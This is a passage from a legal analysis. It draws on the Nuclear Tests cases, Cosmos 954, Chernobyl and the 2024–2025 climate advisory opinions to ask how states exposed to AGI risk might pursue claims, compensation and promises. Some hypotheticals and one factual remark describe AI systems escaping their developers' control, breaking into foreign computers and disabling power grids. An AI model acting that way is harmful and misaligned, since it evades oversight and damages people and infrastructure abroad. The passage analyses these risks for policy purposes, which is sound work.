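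New Zealand distinguished more sharply between entry and harm. The International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France), Interim Protection* (1973) records that New Zealand claimed a right that no radioactive material from the tests enter its territory, and a separate right that any material that did enter cause no harm. New Zealand counted "apprehension, anxiety and concern" as harm. It also argued that only a benefit can justify extra exposure to radiation, and that the French tests brought New Zealanders none. A state exposed to AGI risk could not make exactly the same argument about benefits, because most countries get some benefit from AI.

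Both governments also claimed that every state has a right to be free of such tests. Judge de Castro would have rejected that claim because, as he wrote in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge de Castro* (1974), a state must rely on a right of its own and cannot appoint itself spokesman for the international community. But he would have given the complaint about fallout on Australian soil a full hearing. He compared the fallout to smoke drifting onto a neighbour's land, which Roman law already prohibited, and cited Trail Smelter. He left open whether such an intrusion is unlawful in itself or only if it does damage.

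Treating fallout as unlawful merely because it crosses a border is hard to defend, because smoke from ordinary industry also crosses borders and the Trail Smelter rule covered only serious injury. Australia could have narrowed its claim to deliberate explosions that spread a substance many scientists thought harmful at any dose. Even the narrower claim would have been inconsistent with Australia's past conduct, since, as Judge Gros pointed out, it had approved of earlier British and American atmospheric tests and taken part in them. A country exposed to AGI risk might face the same objection if it had tried to attract AI developers with cheap land and electricity.

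### France's position

France refused to take part in the case and told the Court by letter that it had no jurisdiction. Australia relied on a 1928 treaty on the peaceful settlement of disputes, which France said had lapsed with the League of Nations, and on France's 1966 declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. That declaration excluded "disputes concerning activities connected with national defence". According to Judge de Castro, France had added the exclusion six weeks before its first test in the Pacific. He thought the exclusion plainly covered the tests, but that the 1928 treaty still gave the Court jurisdiction.

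France therefore used national security mainly to argue that no court could hear the dispute. On the substance, it said its tests broke no rule as long as nobody could show damage from them. It asked Australia to say what limit the law set on atomic pollution, if Australia thought there was one. It dismissed worries about long-term effects as conjecture. It also told New Zealand that its precautions for people near the test site would protect distant populations all the more.

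A government hosting AGI development could make nearly all of France's arguments. Its claim that the harm is conjectural would be stronger than France's, because by 1973 scientists had measured fallout and studied what radiation does to the body, whereas nobody has observed an AGI catastrophe. Its assurance that distant populations are safe would be weaker, because fallout thins out with distance but an engineered virus or an AI system that copies itself does not.

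### The interim order of 1973

On 22 June 1973, about six weeks after Australia filed its case, the Court indicated by 8 votes to 6 that France should avoid tests that deposited fallout on Australian territory. It made a matching order for New Zealand, the Cook Islands, Niue and the Tokelau Islands.

The judges considered it enough that the evidence did "not exclude the possibility" of proving irreparable damage later. They did not find that the tests had hurt anyone. A state exposed to AGI risk could probably meet that standard, although it could not meet the Trail Smelter standard. It would first have to show a plausible basis for the Court's jurisdiction, as Australia had.

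The order protected only the right each country claimed concerning fallout on its territory. The Court saw no need to protect the wider claimed right to be free of tests or the freedom of the high seas. Garfield Barwick, the judge Australia appointed for the case, understood the order as protecting the inviolability of Australian territory, but the Court's reasoning about possible damage fits an ordinary claim of harm at least as well. The order therefore cannot safely be cited as a ruling that imposing a risk on a country without its consent violates its sovereignty.

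France held further test series in July and August 1973 and from June to September 1974. Australia and New Zealand told the Court that fallout had again reached them and that France had broken the interim order. The Court recorded their complaints but imposed no consequence. It did not rule that its interim orders are legally binding until 2001, in the LaGrand case between Germany and the United States. An order issued within six weeks could arrive during an AI training run that lasts several months, but it would stop the run only if the host government chose to comply.

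### How a promise ended the case

In June 1974 the French President's office announced that France would be ready to move its tests underground after that summer's series. France told New Zealand in a note that the summer tests would be the last in the atmosphere "in the normal course of events". In July the President told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the Defence Minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975. He acknowledged leaving out "in the normal course of events" when someone remarked on it.

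In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974), the International Court of Justice held by 9 votes to 6 that these statements, taken together, bound France. A state can bind itself by a declaration if it speaks publicly and intends to be bound. The declaration can be oral, and no other state has to accept it or give anything in return. The Court based this rule on good faith, which also makes treaties binding, because states must be able to rely on each other's public undertakings. It said that judges should interpret a statement narrowly when it limits a state's freedom, but it found the French statements clear. The President could speak for France, he had addressed the whole world, and France could not reconsider its commitment at will.

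The judges said that Australia's real aim was to end the tests. France now had a legal duty to end them, so the dispute had disappeared and the Court had nothing left to decide. It therefore never ruled on whether the tests were lawful, or finally decided whether it had jurisdiction.

Australia had asked for a declaration that further tests would be unlawful, as well as an order to stop them. The Court treated the declaration as a means of stopping the tests. New Zealand had asked only for a declaration, but the Court looked at New Zealand's diplomatic letters, in which the Prime Minister had called ending the tests "the one question at issue between us". It reached the same result in both cases.

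The Australian government did not think it had received a binding promise. Its Attorney-General had told the Senate in September that France still reserved the right to test in the atmosphere. The Court relied on later statements without reopening the hearings, and Barwick, in a dissent published by the International Court of Justice (1974), called this procedure unjust. De Castro saw no sign that France had meant to take on an obligation as firm as a treaty. His reading is more plausible, because France denied the Court's jurisdiction and insisted that its tests were legal, so it was unlikely to have meant to give up its freedom to test permanently at a press conference.

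France did keep the promise. It may have done so because of the judgment, or simply because it no longer needed atmospheric tests.

The Court noted that Australia had not claimed damages, so France's promise to stop testing could satisfy everything Australia had asked for. An exposed state that wanted a ruling on AGI could therefore claim some compensation, perhaps for the cost of monitoring foreign models, and say in its diplomatic letters that it also wanted the legal question answered.

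### New Zealand's return in 1995

The 1974 judgments allowed each applicant to return to the Court if the "basis" of its judgment were affected. On 13 June 1995, France announced a final series of eight underground tests at Mururoa and a second atoll, Fangataufa. New Zealand returned to the Court in August. Australia, Samoa, Solomon Islands, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia asked to join the case.

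New Zealand argued that people in 1974 had believed underground tests were safe, but that newer evidence contradicted this. Some experts feared that repeated explosions had weakened Mururoa so much that it might split open and release radioactive waste into the sea. New Zealand also argued that the law now required France to assess the environmental impact before testing, with no exception for national security, and that the precautionary principle required France to show in advance that its tests would cause no contamination. France answered that the tests were harmless and that the 1974 case had concerned only atmospheric tests.

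In *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), the International Court of Justice dismissed New Zealand's request by 12 votes to 3. The Court had based its earlier judgment on France's promise to end atmospheric tests, so only new atmospheric tests could have reopened the case. The judges therefore did not consider the evidence about the atolls or the new environmental law. France had already carried out the first test on 5 September, 17 days before the ruling. Kelly reported for Reuters that New Zealand's Prime Minister, Jim Bolger, said the decision rested "on purely technical grounds". This was a fair description, because the Court had said expressly that its order did not affect states' environmental obligations, and it confirmed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that such obligations exist.

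An exposed state could have the same problem if it accepted a narrow promise about AGI. Suppose the United States promised that no American company would use more than a certain amount of computing power in a training run, and Kenya dropped its complaint in return. If developers then achieved the same dangerous abilities by running thousands of copies of a smaller model together, the risk would return even though the United States had kept its promise. Kenya would do better with a promise about the abilities themselves, or one that required new talks whenever methods changed. But a broad promise is usually vaguer, and the Court said it would read such statements narrowly.

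### How far the parallel with AGI goes

France wanted its own nuclear deterrent, and a host government may similarly argue that it cannot let a rival reach AGI first. France had excluded disputes over activities "connected with" national defence from the court's jurisdiction. De Castro thought that this phrase ruled out any narrow reading, so a similar clause might cover a private laboratory that sold models to the armed forces. Such a clause could keep a case out of court, though it would not make the risk lawful.

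The victims are scattered in both cases, but the number of deaths is distributed differently. In the hypothetical fallout example, each cancer would occur independently, so there would be about a 73% chance of at least one death and almost no chance of a thousand. With AGI, the deaths might come all at once or not at all, so a court could not wait for better statistics the way it could with fallout.

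France's tests were also easier to attribute to a state. The French state exploded the devices itself, so Australia did not have to prove that a regulator had been careless, as Kenya usually would in a case about AGI.

The biggest difference is that fallout from the French tests landed in Australia, whereas nothing from a training run in Texas enters Kenya unless the run goes wrong. Australia claimed a right to decide what happens on its own territory. Kenya would have to extend this to a right to refuse a mere chance of harm from events elsewhere. Such a right has a decent moral case when the possible harm is extinction, since no government of an exposed state has consented to that risk. It is legally speculative, because the Court has not accepted even Australia's narrower claim. The sovereignty argument fits better where an AI system has already entered computers in Kenya without permission.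 Kenya could then object to the intrusion itself, even if it had trouble proving damage.

### Whether safety promises could bind

The 1974 reasoning could apply to a government's promise about AI. Suppose the US President announced that no American company would train a model able to design a pandemic virus until independent inspectors had approved its safeguards. The President can speak for the United States, the promise is specific, and other states might rely on it. If the President also made clear that the country meant to be bound, the United States would have a legal duty to hold its companies to the promise, even without a treaty or a United Nations vote. A statement that the government "takes AI safety seriously" would create no such duty, because nobody could say what would breach it.

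Governments have had half a century to learn from France's experience, and a careful one would describe its promise as current policy to avoid being bound by it. Judges have also become more cautious about treating such statements as binding. In 1986 a chamber of the Court declined to hold Mali to its president's remarks about a border dispute with Burkina Faso, partly because the two countries could easily have made a formal agreement. An ordinary agreement was less practical for France in 1974 because it was addressing the whole world. A promise about AGI would resemble the French one more closely, since nearly 200 states are exposed to the risk, although two rivals who wanted to restrain each other would be wiser to sign a treaty.

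The rule concerns declarations by states, so a company's promise does not bind in this way. If the head of an AI company pledged on television to stop training at a certain danger level, Kenya could not invoke the pledge against the United States under the 1974 judgment. Customers or investors might be able to enforce the pledge under national law, depending on its wording. A government could also turn it into an international obligation by publicly committing to make the company comply.

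An exposed state could use even an unenforceable pledge as evidence. A company that promises to stop at a danger level has acknowledged that the danger is plausible and that stopping is feasible. If the company later drops the pledge and its government does nothing, the government will find it harder to claim that it knew of no risk or had no reasonable way to act.

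## Compensation after Cosmos 954 and Chernobyl

In 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over Canada. Canada asked the Soviet Union for money, which Australia and New Zealand had not done in their dispute with France, and recovered some of it under a treaty on damage from space objects. In 1986, fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear power station did far more damage across Europe, but the Soviet Union paid other countries nothing.

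### A satellite breaks up over Canada

The Soviet Union launched Cosmos 954, a satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, in September 1977. On 24 January 1978 it broke up over Canada, and debris fell on the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet government had not warned Canada. Its ambassador said later that day that the reactor was designed to burn up completely and that any pollution would be insignificant. Canadian searchers then found some fragments that were radioactive enough to kill.

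The search and clean-up lasted until October and cost nearly C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70 of this, according to the documents collected by Japan's space agency, JAXA, in *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981). Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, explain that Canada left out what it would have spent on staff and equipment anyway. It also left out interest and the cost of American help.

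### Strict liability for space objects

Canada relied mainly on the Space Liability Convention of 1972. Under Article II, as reproduced in JAXA's *Convention on International Liability for Damage*, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. Canada therefore had to show that debris from Cosmos 954 had caused damage, but not that Soviet engineers had been careless. For damage in orbit, a state is liable only if it was at fault. This matches Fletcher's distinction between the family under the flight path and the two pilots.

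A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility. The United States would therefore owe compensation if a private rocket launched from Florida hit a house in Kenya, even if American officials had supervised the company well. An AI treaty on the same model would make a government pay for damage from any system trained on its territory, whether or not it had exercised due diligence.

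The two sides could still argue about what counted as damage. The convention covers death, injury, impaired health and harm to property, but nobody was hurt and most of the debris fell on almost empty land. Canada said that the radioactive debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that Canada had a duty to limit the damage by cleaning up. The legal scholar Haanappel denied that the convention covered the cost of preventing damage. Schwartz and Berlin thought this reading was too literal, because a state that must limit its losses should be able to recover the cost of doing so.

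Canada also made two wider arguments. The first was that the satellite had violated Canadian sovereignty merely by entering Canadian territory, which Schwartz and Berlin considered a very weak claim. The second was that absolute liability for highly dangerous activities had become a general principle of law that applied even without a treaty. No tribunal ruled on either argument, because the two governments settled.

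### What the Soviet Union admitted

The Soviet Union admitted that the satellite was its own and that debris found in Canada came from it, but not that it owed anything. In its reply to the claim, it called the crash an "unintentional emergency landing".

After three rounds of talks in 1980, the two governments signed a protocol on 2 April 1981. The Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with" the satellite's disintegration. The protocol does not mention liability or the convention. The payment was just under half of Canada's claim and about 21% of what Canada had spent.

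The settlement is therefore poor evidence that states accept strict liability as custom. The convention probably still helped Canada a good deal, because Canada did not have to prove negligence in the design of a satellite it had never been allowed to inspect. Canada could also have asked for a claims commission if the talks had failed.

### Why nobody claimed for Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were running an experiment with the emergency cooling system switched off when the reactor exploded. Two days later, a worker set off a radiation alarm at a nuclear power plant in Sweden, and the Swedes found high radiation readings across the country. Malone's *The Chernobyl Accident* records the losses that farmers and governments reported in the following weeks. A European Community ban on food imports cost Poland about $1 million in May alone. Italian farmers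 said they were losing $3.3 million a day, and West Germany thought its damage might reach billions.

After Chernobyl, West Germany demanded that the Soviet Union pay, Swedish officials looked into suing, and an Italian farmer sued in an Italian court for $730. But no government brought a formal international claim. The Soviet Union had not joined either of the main nuclear liability treaties. It had also not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Probably Not Required to Pay Damages, Law Experts Say* noted at the time.

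Some governments also feared setting a precedent. Britain considered a claim but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might then demand compensation from Britain for acid rain. Proving the loss would have been difficult too. Much of it came from unsold food, and Malone notes that international claims usually do not cover purely economic loss.

The lack of a strict liability rule only partly explains why other states did not bring claims against the Soviet Union over Chernobyl. According to Malone, the Soviet Union acknowledged that its operators had been negligent, so those states had a respectable case based on fault and still did not bring it. This is discouraging for states exposed to AGI risk, because the governments best able to sue a careless host state may have AI companies of their own, and so the same reason to hesitate that Britain had.

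Governments compensated their own farmers instead. Britain had paid Welsh farmers more than £8.9 million by April 1998 (Brady, *Chernobyl compensation for Welsh farmers nears £9m*, 1998), and nearly 400 British farms were still under restrictions in 2003 (Moss, 2003). West German law required the government to compensate its farmers. The Soviet Union said it had paid $1.12 billion to 116,000 Soviet evacuees, or about $9,700 each (Los Angeles Times, *Moscow Pays Chernobyl Disaster Victims $1.12 Billion*, 1986).

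Governments agreed on two treaties through the International Atomic Energy Agency before the end of 1986. One requires states to notify others of a nuclear accident that might affect them, and the other covers assistance after an accident. Neither makes the state where the accident happened pay for the damage. Warnings were much easier to agree on than compensation, probably because they cost little and any government might need one. A similar treaty on AI could require a host government to warn other countries when a system escapes its developer's control or breaks into foreign computers, as some systems did in 2026.

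### The failure to agree on a general rule

Outside treaties, states have sometimes paid for accidents without accepting that the law required them to. After an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954 injured Japanese fishermen, the United States paid Japan $2 million without addressing its legal liability. A Swedish member of the International Law Commission cited the payment in 1956 to support liability without fault. But a voluntary payment is weak evidence of opinio juris, the belief that a practice is legally required.

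*Reparations, Climate Change, and the Background Rules of International Law* (2025) describes several later attempts to create a general rule. At the Stockholm conference in 1972, Brazil, China, Canada, Australia and others proposed strict liability for transboundary harm. Other delegations objected, and the conference only asked states to cooperate in developing the law on compensation.

In the International Law Commission's work on hazardous activities, Quentin-Baxter wanted prevention to come first, with something like strict liability as a last resort if a loss occurred. Barboza at first proposed that states should be strictly liable. Pemmaraju recounts that critics objected because the activities were lawful. Barboza then proposed that the state should pay only if it had failed to exercise due diligence, while the company running the activity should pay regardless of fault. By 1997 the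 United Kingdom, Japan and the Czech Republic preferred to drop the work on liability, though most states that commented wanted to finish it.

The result was the International Law Commission's non-binding *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006). They call for "prompt and adequate compensation" and for states to adopt the necessary national laws. The operator (whoever controls the activity) should normally pay without proof of fault, although the law may cap the amount. Industry or state funds should help if the operator cannot cover the loss. In its commentary, the Commission observed that states had accepted liability themselves "essentially in the case of outer space activities". It did not try to determine which of the principles were already customary law.

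If a host state has been diligent and the company has no money, the victims may get nothing. The judges who gave the 2011 opinion on seabed mining noticed the same gap and suggested a trust fund. The principles also cover only the physical harm that the 2001 articles on prevention cover, so a company whose data an AI system stole might have no claim under them.

### A compensation system for AI

Tran (2026) outlines what a global compensation system for cross-border AI harm might include but does not propose a specific design. The main elements are strict liability, a rule directing all claims to one responsible party, pooled compensation funds, and risk-sharing between countries.

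The closest model is the liability regime for nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and its later amendments, a reactor's operator is liable whether or not it was at fault, and victims do not have to identify which supplier or contractor made the mistake. Compensation comes in three layers: at least €700 million from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the reactor's host state, and €300 million from the member states together. Tran also draws on the no-fault scheme that the World Health Organization and its partners set up for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, which paid people in countries where suing a manufacturer would have been hopeless.

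Choosing the responsible party would be harder for AI. A reactor has one operator, but a hospital in Nairobi might use a chatbot that a small local company built on an American model. If the local company had to pay for every accident, a serious one would bankrupt it and leave most victims with nothing. Making the American developer pay would hold it responsible for changes it did not make and perhaps could not see. For severe harm, the developer is usually the better choice, because it has more money and more influence over what the model can do. It could then recover part of the cost from the local company.

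### A hacked company

Suppose an AI agent being tested in California breaks into a Kenyan shipping company, which spends $2 million investigating and restoring its systems. Compensation would work well here because the victim is easy to identify, the loss is measurable, and an insurer could cover it. Strict liability would also spare the company from proving what the developer should have done differently.

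The company would still need to prove which system was responsible. One of the Cosmos fragments had Cyrillic lettering, and the Soviet Union had reported the launch to the United Nations. An AI agent might not leave such clear evidence. A treaty would therefore have to require developers to keep records of what their agents do and let investigators see those records.

The treaty would also need to define damage broadly. Most of the company's $2 million might go on finding out what the agent had accessed, even if it had changed nothing. These costs resemble what Canada spent searching for debris, and a developer could repeat Haanappel's objection unless the treaty expressly covered them.

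### A regional infrastructure failure

Suppose instead that an AI system disables power grids across East Africa for ten days, and 100 million people lose an average of €5 a day. The losses would total €5 billion, before any payments for deaths. The three Paris layers together would provide €1.5 billion, which is 30% of the total, or an average of €15 per person.

A larger fund could cover the rest and pay people fixed sums quickly, without asking each shopkeeper for accounts. But insurers can pool risks cheaply only when most policyholders are unlikely to claim at the same time. If grid operators in many countries used the same model, one fault could produce claims from all of them at once. Private insurance would probably run out, so governments would have to guarantee the fund.

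Tran worries that public guarantees would leave profits with the companies and losses with taxpayers, and might encourage carelessness. This objection is strong if the exposed countries' taxpayers have to contribute, but weaker if the host government provides the guarantee, because that government can regulate the developers and charge them for it. It would also have a financial reason to demand better safeguards.

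The main obstacle is getting host governments to agree. Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make an agreement difficult. In climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu proposed an international insurance scheme for small island states threatened by rising seas, modelled on the rules for nuclear accidents and oil spills. It gained little support, partly because the likely victims had little to offer rich countries in return. Kenya would have the same problem, although a large group of exposed states could make compensation a condition of access to their markets.

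### Human extinction

Neither a larger fund nor a stricter liability rule would help after human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. Liability would also do little to deter the risk in advance. With the earlier illustrative figures of a 0.1% chance of extinction and $10 million for each life, the expected harm to the 7.95 billion people outside the United States would be $79.5 trillion. A company worth $1 trillion would have an expected liability of zero, because no court would survive to hear the case. Even if one did, the company could lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability would be only $1 billion. If a safety measure could remove the whole risk for $2 billion, its benefit to people abroad would be almost 40,000 times its cost, but the threat of damages would give the company no reason to pay for it.

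Compulsory insurance has a similar weakness. An insurer that will never have to pay for an extinction has no financial reason to include it in the premium. It would still want to prevent smaller accidents, and its inspections might reduce the extinction risk if the same failures could cause both. A treaty could strengthen this effect by making developers pay extra for near misses, such as a system that escaped its test environment but did little damage. This would help only if near misses came before the fatal accident and somebody reported them.

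States therefore have to address the worst case before it happens, through duties such as the assessment and authorisation in the 2001 articles. Money can still help if it comes early enough, for example from a fee on large training runs that pays for independent testing. Quentin-Baxter warned that compensation should not become "a tariff for causing avoidable harm". The United States might one day offer exposed states a generous compensation fund if they stopped asking for inspections or limits on training. Kenya could reasonably accept such an offer for hacked companies and perhaps for power failures, but not for extinction, when the fund would be worthless.

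## The climate advisory opinions of 2024 and 2025

Climate change is the harm considered by international courts that most resembles AGI risk. It reaches every country, comes largely from private activity, and falls hardest on states that did little to cause it. According to the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4%. Between May 2024 and July 2025, three international courts gave advisory opinions on what states must do about climate change.

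### Vanuatu's campaign

Law students at the University of the South Pacific started the campaign for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, according to Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's summary. Vanuatu's government took up their idea, and in September 2021 it led a group of small island states that set out to get the opinion, as Norton Rose Fulbright recounts. Unlike Vanuatu's insurance proposal of 1991, this plan needed only votes in the UN General Assembly, where every state has one. More than 130 states backed the request, and the Assembly sent it to the Court on 29 March 2023.

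The Assembly asked what states must do under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, and what the legal consequences are if they cause significant harm. Because the question was not limited to climate treaties, the Court read it in paragraph 98 as a request to consider the whole of international law, which allowed it to apply customary law. Anyone drafting a similar question about AI would have good reason to use equally broad wording.

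Vanuatu also joined the Commission of Small Island States on Climate Change and International Law, which put a narrower question to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in December 2022. China, India and Saudi Arabia were among the states that took part in the hearings, according to ITLOS's *Request for an Advisory Opinion*.

### The three opinions

ITLOS gave the first opinion, on 21 May 2024. According to its *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control them. Operative paragraph 3(c) calls the standard of due diligence stringent because of "the high risks of serious and irreversible harm", and paragraph 3(d) adds that it can be even more stringent for pollution that crosses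 borders. States do not have to stop all emissions at once, as the law firm Freshfields' *On land and at sea* points out. The tribunal did not address the consequences of a breach. In paragraph 148 it limited itself to what states must do, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *“Stringent Due Diligence”, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*.

Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for an opinion in January 2023. The court received more than 260 written observations, adopted its opinion on 29 May 2025 and released it on 3 July (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). The opinion recognised a right to a healthy climate as part of the existing right to a healthy environment, according to JURIST's *Inter-American court affirms legal right to a healthy climate* (2025). Celorio (2025) writes in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and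 Human Rights* that it sets an "enhanced due diligence standard" for states.

Neither opinion is easy to use against the United States over AGI. A training run is not marine pollution, and the United States has joined neither the law of the sea convention nor the American Convention on Human Rights. Human rights law has the advantage of not requiring environmental harm, so the right to life covers a patient who dies when an AI system cuts off a hospital's power. But anyone bringing a claim over the death of a patient in Kenya would first have to show that the United States owed human rights duties to people there.

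The International Court of Justice gave its unanimous opinion on 23 July 2025. It found binding duties in the climate treaties, the law of the sea and human rights law. It also found that customary international law requires every state to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it, and these two duties matter most for AGI.

### Whether the duty covers a global problem

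Some states, which the opinion does not name, denied that the customary duty of prevention applied to climate change. They argued that the Court had applied the duty only to direct harm across a border, whereas greenhouse gases cause damage through their combined effect on the whole planet. The Court responded in paragraph 134 by citing its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which had extended the duty to areas beyond national control, and concluded that the duty also covers global environmental problems.

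A state hosting AGI development would find this objection less useful. The Court noted in paragraph 277 that climate change differs from ordinary transboundary harm because activities in all states cause it. A catastrophe from a training run in Texas would be closer to the ordinary kind, since the run has an operator and a location.

The host state's stronger argument is that the duty protects only the environment. The exposed state's best reply is a phrase in paragraph 133, where the Court mentions "the general nature of the no harm principle" and describes the environmental duty as derived from it, citing the Corfu Channel case. Like the Court's use of that case in Pulp Mills, this suggests a broader duty. But the phrase comes from a summary of what most participants had argued, and the Court's conclusion does not depend on it, so it is weak support for a duty to prevent harm to power grids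 or elections.

Other states argued that only the climate treaties applied, since these were careful compromises that displaced more general rules. IISD's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) attributes this argument to some high-emitting countries. It would have favored them, because the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each state write its own climate plan, although the Court held that this freedom has limits. In paragraphs 168 to 171, the Court found no conflict between the treaties and customary law, and no sign that states had meant the treaties to replace it.

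The same argument arose over compensation. Under the decision adopting the Paris Agreement, the Agreement's article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability. The Court accepted that reading of the article but held, in paragraphs 414 to 420, that the ordinary rules on state responsibility still apply. Several states had said this in formal declarations when they joined the treaties.

### A stringent standard for states and their companies

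The Court called the standard of diligence for protecting the climate stringent. Scientists had "indisputably established" the character of the risk, and every state faces it, so the Court could set a general standard without examining each country in turn (paragraphs 137 and 138). How much each state must do still depends on its means, so the Court expects more of a developing country as it grows richer (paragraph 292).

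Some participants objected that companies' emissions are not acts of the state, but the Court relied on the state's own failure to regulate. It treated the state's breach of duty as the wrongful act, not the emissions themselves. Under paragraph 427, a state may break the law by failing to take appropriate action on emissions, for example by licensing or subsidising fossil fuel producers.

By analogy, a host government would not break the law just by giving tax breaks to AI data centres, but an exposed state could cite the tax breaks as evidence of carelessness if the government had asked for no safety testing in return. The tax breaks would also make it harder for the government to claim that it had no influence over the developer.

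The Court said that states may use general procedures to assess the many small activities that emit greenhouse gases, but that particularly significant projects need their own assessments (paragraph 298). This division would work well for AI. A host state could cover thousands of ordinary training runs with one set of rules and examine the few largest individually.

### Many contributors to one harm

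High emitters can argue that nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular country. Some participants argued that having so many responsible and injured states made it difficult or even impossible to hold any one state responsible. The Court answered in paragraphs 429 to 431 that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution to past and present emissions. An injured state may bring a claim against one wrongdoer without pursuing the others.

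Participants also disagreed about causation. Some thought it impossible to prove, and others wanted the Court to presume it. The Court rejected both positions in paragraph 435. An injured state that wants compensation must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its loss. It must show that climate change contributed to the event that caused the loss, and how much of the damage is due to a particular state or group of states.

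A successful claim may cover only a small part of the damage. In a hypothetical case, a cyclone does $500 million of damage in Vanuatu, and scientists attribute a fifth of it, $100 million, to climate change. Vanuatu sues a state that produced 20% of the world's emissions, so that state's share is $20 million. If careful regulation would have prevented half of those emissions, the wrongful part is $10 million, or 2% of the damage. The Court did not prescribe this calculation, and another tribunal might divide the loss differently. The Court did say that judges may exceptionally award a lump sum when the exact amount is uncertain (paragraph 454).

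A state can be responsible without having caused any damage. The Court said in paragraph 433 that a breach is complete once a state has failed in its duty, and that causation matters only for reparation. An exposed state could therefore argue, before any disaster, that a host government is already in breach because it has no system for regulating frontier training runs.

### Remedies, and who may ask for them

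A state in breach must still perform its original duty. It must also end any continuing breach, which may mean revoking the laws or administrative measures responsible (paragraph 447), and it may have to promise not to repeat the breach. If the breach has caused damage, the state owes full reparation, which can include rebuilding infrastructure, restoring ecosystems, paying compensation and making a formal apology.

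For AGI, the duty to stop a breach is the most valuable of these because it applies whether or not harm has occurred. If the breach was a failure to assess a training run, the host government could end it by assessing the run properly rather than stopping the run altogether, though it might have to suspend the run in the meantime.

The Court also held that all states have a legal interest in protecting shared parts of the environment, such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Any state may therefore demand an end to a breach of the duty to protect the climate, even if the breach has not harmed it, but an unharmed state cannot claim compensation for itself (paragraphs 440 to 443). This right would help states exposed to AGI risk, since none of them has yet suffered a catastrophe. But the Court's reasoning concerned shared natural resources, so it would fit an engineered virus that threatened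 wildlife everywhere better than an attack on banks. A court would also still need the host state's consent to hear a case.

### What has happened since July 2025

In February 2026 Vanuatu introduced a draft General Assembly resolution to follow up the opinion. The Pacific Islands News Association (PINA) reported this under the headline *Vanuatu introduces draft UN resolution on ICJ demanding full climate compensation* (2026). The Trump administration campaigned against the resolution and pressed Vanuatu to withdraw it (Firmin, *UN Climate Resolution*, 2026).

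On 20 May the Assembly debated several amendments and then adopted a resolution supporting the opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, according to allAfrica (2026). The result is good evidence that most governments accept the Court's account of the law, though the United States can cite its vote against the resolution as evidence that it does not.

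Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that several national courts have cited the opinion, including one that found the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The International Bar Association's *Climate crisis* predicts that the resolution will become a standard reference in future cases. However, the Bonaire ruling concerned a government's duties to people on its own territory, and the Dutch courts had jurisdiction over that government. A Kenyan court could not similarly order the American government to regulate an AI developer.

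Changes in state conduct are harder to find. Internazionale expected no immediate practical effect from the Assembly vote. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, six months after the Court called cooperation on climate change a legal obligation. In November, Vanuatu was still arguing that the opinion must guide that year's UN climate conference, according to PINA's *ICJ Advisory Opinion must guide COP31* (2026). Vanuatu's campaign is a good model for getting an authoritative statement of the law and wide support for it, but so far a much weaker one for changing what a powerful state does.

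### Evidence of climate change and evidence of AGI risk

The participants agreed that the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, were the best available science, so the judges relied mainly on them and did not have to settle a scientific dispute. The IPCC had found that human activities had "unequivocally" caused global warming, and that the surface was 1.1°C warmer in 2011–2020 than in the second half of the nineteenth century. It had also estimated that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people are highly vulnerable to climate change.

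Nobody has comparable measurements for AGI, or even a good equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Regulators can measure the computing power used in a training run, but nobody knows how much more dangerous a run ten times larger would be, if at all.

A court could not apply a stringent standard to AGI on the same grounds, because the International Court of Justice relied on a risk that nobody seriously disputed. The Court said in paragraph 283 that the standard becomes more demanding when generally recognised evidence makes significant harm highly probable. A host state would reply that the evidence on AGI does not meet that test.

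The exposed state would have to rely on the severity of the harm, which also raises the standard (paragraph 275). The law of the sea tribunal likewise gave irreversibility as a reason for its stringent standard, and extinction is irreversible. This argument is strong enough to justify requiring a host government to investigate the risk, test the most capable models and regulate their developers. It gives much weaker support to a specific limit on training, because a court would have no agreed evidence for setting one.

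States acted on climate change before the science was certain. They agreed on the UN climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report, and included the precautionary principle in it. Scientific understanding of AGI risk today looks more like that of climate change in 1990 than in 2025. The Court did not decide when states' climate duties began. It observed in paragraph 97 that the answer may depend on when scientists understood the problem well enough, so a host government could argue against exposed states that the equivalent date for AGI has not arrived.

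### What depends on treaties and what depends on custom

No treaty limits frontier training runs. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but it contains nothing like the Paris Agreement's temperature goal. An exposed state can therefore rely only on the parts of the opinion that rest on general international law.

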